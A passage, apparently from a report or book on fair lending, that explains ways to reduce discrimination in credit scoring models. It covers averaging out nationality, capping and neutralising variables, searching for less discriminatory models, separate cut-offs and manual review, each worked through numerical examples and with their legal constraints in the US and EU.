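The method of Pope and Sydnor keeps length of residence but removes the part of its weight that comes from nationality. The lender first fits the model with nationality as an input. In the thousand-applicant example, this gives a base risk of 4%, plus 1 percentage point for short residence and 3 for foreign nationality. When scoring applicants, the lender then gives everyone the average value for nationality. Foreign nationals are 20% of the applicants, so this value is 0.2:

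long residence: 4% + 3 × 0.2 = 4.6%

short residence: 4% + 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.6%

Everyone passes the 6% cut-off. The model still ranks people with short residence as riskier, but it no longer exaggerates the difference. Among people with the same nationality and length of residence, having a new account has no effect of its own, so the model gives it no weight. Account age therefore can't serve as a proxy, as it did after deletion.

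A decision tree would probably sort everyone with a nationality value of 0.2 into the same branch as citizens. The lender can instead score each applicant twice, once as a citizen and once as a foreign national, and add 80% of the first result to 20% of the second. For applicants with short residence, this again gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% = 5.6%.

The method leaves genuine differences in place. If the cut-off were 5%, the lender would still refuse everyone with short residence, which means 60% of the foreign nationals and 4% of the citizens. The method makes the score less accurate for each group, since the model underestimates foreign nationals' risk by 2.4 percentage points and overestimates citizens' by 0.6. The lender's expected profit falls to €12,500, because it now lends to recently arrived foreign nationals whose average risk is 8%. Pope and Sydnor found that their method predicted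 better than leaving out contentious variables, but their data came from a US programme for unemployed workers.

The lender needs the nationality of past borrowers, though not of new applicants. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about sex, race or national origin outside mortgage lending. Kumar and colleagues describe an exception for voluntary surveys that test whether a lender complies with the law, but few lenders use it. Because the exception covers only testing, a lender probably could not use the answers to set a model's weights.

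American lawyers also dispute whether the method itself is lawful. The argument for it is that two applicants who give the same answers always get the same score, whatever their group. The argument against it is that the lender sorts past borrowers by a protected trait when setting the weights, with the aim of changing how the groups fare. *Race-Aware Algorithms* observes that designers who want to reduce bias must take protected traits into account, and that scholars have begun to question whether this is legal. The argument for the method seems stronger, because the weights depend more on the trait when it is left out.

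Few lenders want to test that argument in court. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists involved in US lending. Many lenders kept data on race and sex away from the people who built their models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the test results that showed what was wrong with it.

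European lenders may hold data on nationality and can probably use the method for that trait. German lenders may be unable to use it for sex, because section 37a forbids using a person's sex to create a score, and a court could apply that ban to training too.

### Capping, binning and giving everyone the same value

A lender can also use the variable in less detail, for example by capping length of residence at two years so that longer residence earns no extra points. On the invented scorecard, an applicant with five years' residence who otherwise matches the first applicant scores 97 points, and the lender refuses the loan. If everyone with at least two years' residence got the full 25 points, this applicant would score 110 and get the loan. Refitting the scorecard would probably lower the 25 points a little, because the group would now include people who arrived between two and ten years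 ago.

A cap also stops a flexible model from inferring a person's age at arrival, so the model would treat a 40-year-old who arrived at four the same as one born in the country.

The cap does not help people with less than two years' residence, who can still score at most 95 points on this scorecard. To help them, the lender would also have to reduce the penalty. Giving them 10 points instead of none would raise their maximum score to 105.

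Binning treats a range of values as one. A lender could combine "none" and "one or two" dependants, so that only people with three or more lose points. Neither binning nor capping needs data on nationality or sex, which makes both easier to use in the United States. But the lender needs repayment records to choose the boundaries. If default rates keep falling until the fifth year of residence, a cap at two years discards useful information.

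At the extreme, the lender gives every applicant the same value for the variable but leaves it in the model. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* calls this neutralising a variable. It found that neutralising one variable could be enough for a model to pass a fairness test without losing much accuracy, and that this worked better than methods that retrain the model. Some of that evidence comes from the German loan data with mislabelled sex, but the logic is sound, because weight cannot move to another variable unless the lender refits the model.

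For example, if every applicant gets the average value for residence in the scorecard that also uses account age, the model predicts 5.2% for people with new accounts and 4.7% for everyone else, and the lender approves them all. When the lender retrains the model, it must keep residence in the training data and then set it to the average again for every applicant. Otherwise, the new model will shift the weight of residence onto account age. The lender cannot use this method with a variable that the law forbids it to use in creating the score. In Germany, that may include time at address.

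### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Because equally accurate models can refuse different people, a lender can train many models, discard those that predict too poorly, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The lender needs data on the protected characteristic to compare the models, but not to train them.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop. The lender decides what a smaller gap is worth to it and what it costs to train another model. It stops when

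value of reducing the gap by one point × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of one more model

If a reduction of one percentage point is worth €1,000 and a model costs €10, the lender stops once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.01 points. The lender cannot know the expected reduction, so the rule uses an upper limit, which is the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best so far, multiplied by the largest possible improvement. In the simplest version, the largest possible improvement is the whole remaining gap. The chance of improvement falls quickly. If all the models come from the same random process, the sixty-first has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet.

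Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data, including mortgage records. The gap in approval or selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point. Training for the whole experiment cost only about $165. However, the researchers used samples of only 3,000 records and expect models trained on a lender's much larger datasets to differ less.

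The model with the smallest measured gap may have come out best by chance. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and tests each on a separate sample, with a typical measurement error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap would be about 2.5 points on average, but the chosen model would still have a gap of 10 points in use. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The lender can guard against it by testing the chosen model again on applicants whose data were not used in the search.

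Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues describe search much more simply, by removing one variable at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the gap narrows. A few train thousands of models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accept almost no loss of accuracy, although one interviewee pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them for other reasons.

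A lender that tests remedies by removing one variable at a time can choose a bad one. In the thousand-applicant example, this test would favour deleting length of residence and keeping account age, which narrows the gap partly by refusing 60 of the safest citizens. Training the same model many times would not help much if every accurate version relies on length of residence. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as well as many versions of one type, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

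American courts and regulators have never settled how well an alternative must perform. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists versions of the standard ranging from "equally effective" to serving the same purpose with a less discriminatory effect. According to interviews by Black and colleagues, lenders searched for alternatives mainly because regulators inspected their work. The CFPB has since removed the effects test from Regulation B, so lenders of credit cards and personal loans now have less reason to search. In the EU, a better alternative could still help an applicant show that a criterion was unnecessary.

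### Separate models and cut-offs

Separate models for women and men, or for citizens and foreign nationals, can make predictions more accurate, but the lender must know every applicant's group and use it in the decision.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used the online platform's loans described earlier to estimate the effect of adding race and sex to a single model. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. Approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men. For Black applicants, approval rates would fall by 3 points, and Black borrowers' average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points. The researchers present these figures only as an illustration, because US law would not allow the model. Greater accuracy would also hurt the applicants whom fair lending law was largely meant to protect.

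With separate cut-offs, the lender keeps the scores unchanged but accepts a higher predicted risk from one group. In the thousand-applicant example, a lender with a cut-off of 7.5% for foreign nationals and 6% for citizens would approve every foreign national. It would still refuse the 30 returning citizens, whose actual risk is 5%, while approving 120 foreign nationals with the same length of residence and an actual risk of 8%. Separate cut-offs for women and men would be direct discrimination in the EU and disparate treatment in the United States.

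A lender can lawfully use a separate scorecard for everyone with a short credit history, whatever their nationality. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model trained on everybody tends to work best for the majority, because most of its training data comes from them. A scorecard for short histories could rely more on income and employment. To build one, the lender would need data on enough past borrowers with short histories, which is a problem if it has usually refused such applicants.

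### Manual review of thin files

Staff who review a thin file can read a foreign credit report or telephone an employer, which an automated score cannot do. In the thousand-applicant example, a reviewer who checked the jobs of the 150 recent arrivals could approve the 90 with secure jobs, whose risk is 5%. Each of these loans brings an expected profit of €10, or €900 altogether, so each of the 150 reviews must cost less than €6 to be worthwhile. Few reviewers could read a foreign credit report for that amount. For loans ten times as large, the limit would be about €60, which is more realistic.

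Reviewers can also bring back the unequal treatment that scoring was supposed to reduce. Witnesses told Congress before it passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that some lenders required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. The loan examiners at the British high-cost lender were stricter with immigrants than long-run profit justified. A lender should therefore give reviewers written criteria, record their reasons and compare their decisions across groups, as it would when testing a model.

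### A choice for length of residence

Suppose the lender in the thousand-applicant example must decide what to do about residence, and also has data on account age.

| Remedy | Foreign nationals approved | Citizens approved | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scoring residence | 40% | 96% | €14,600 |
| Delete residence, keep account age | 45% | 92.5% | €13,500 |
| Average out nationality | 100% | 100% | €12,500 |
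| Score job security | 50% | 100% | €17,100, less the cost of checks |

The lender should first add job security to the model, which lets it approve every applicant with a risk below the cut-off and requires no data on nationality. It can then also delete length of residence. With both changes, a new account would add only about half a percentage point to the predicted risk, too little to change any decision. The lender would not have to defend a residence criterion in court, though it may have to defend its use of job security.

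A European lender that has data on nationality but cannot check jobs cheaply should average out the effect of nationality. This costs €2,100 compared with scoring residence as before, but most of the old weight on residence came from nationality, and a court would have good reason to reject that weight. An American lender without such data could neutralise residence instead, and would also approve everyone in this example. With either remedy, about half of the recently arrived foreign nationals who gain a loan have an 11% risk of default. The lender could offer new borrowers smaller loans at first, so that a default does less damage to both sides.

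### A choice for the number of dependants

The lone mother of three who earns $3,400 a month after tax passes the affordability check with $125 to spare, but the lender refuses her mortgage because the hypothetical scorecard deducts 15 points for her children.

The affordability check should still count children, because they add to a borrower's expenses, but it can measure those expenses better. The lender could use the standard amount for the household as a minimum and add any childcare or maintenance payments above what that amount allows. If the mother spends $650 a month on her children instead of the $575 in the table, she still passes with $50 to spare. A father who lives alone with the same income, housing costs and debts would appear to have $700 to spare if the lender counted only children at home. If he pays $750 a month in maintenance, he is $50 short. A lender that counted these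 payments would refuse him because of the money he owes, and it would treat a mother who paid maintenance the same way.

The lender should then refit the default model on borrowers who passed the improved check, and compare default rates by number of dependants separately for women and men. In the earlier example of double counting, refitting removes the deduction, so the mother scores 110 points and gets her mortgage. In the United States, a mortgage lender could not lawfully deduct points for children at home in any case.

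The car loan study suggests that mothers of three or more children may still default more often while fathers do not. If so, one deduction for everybody would be wrong for both. The lender could not lawfully apply a deduction only to women, so it would have to find out what was causing the extra defaults, such as lost working hours, and measure that for every applicant.
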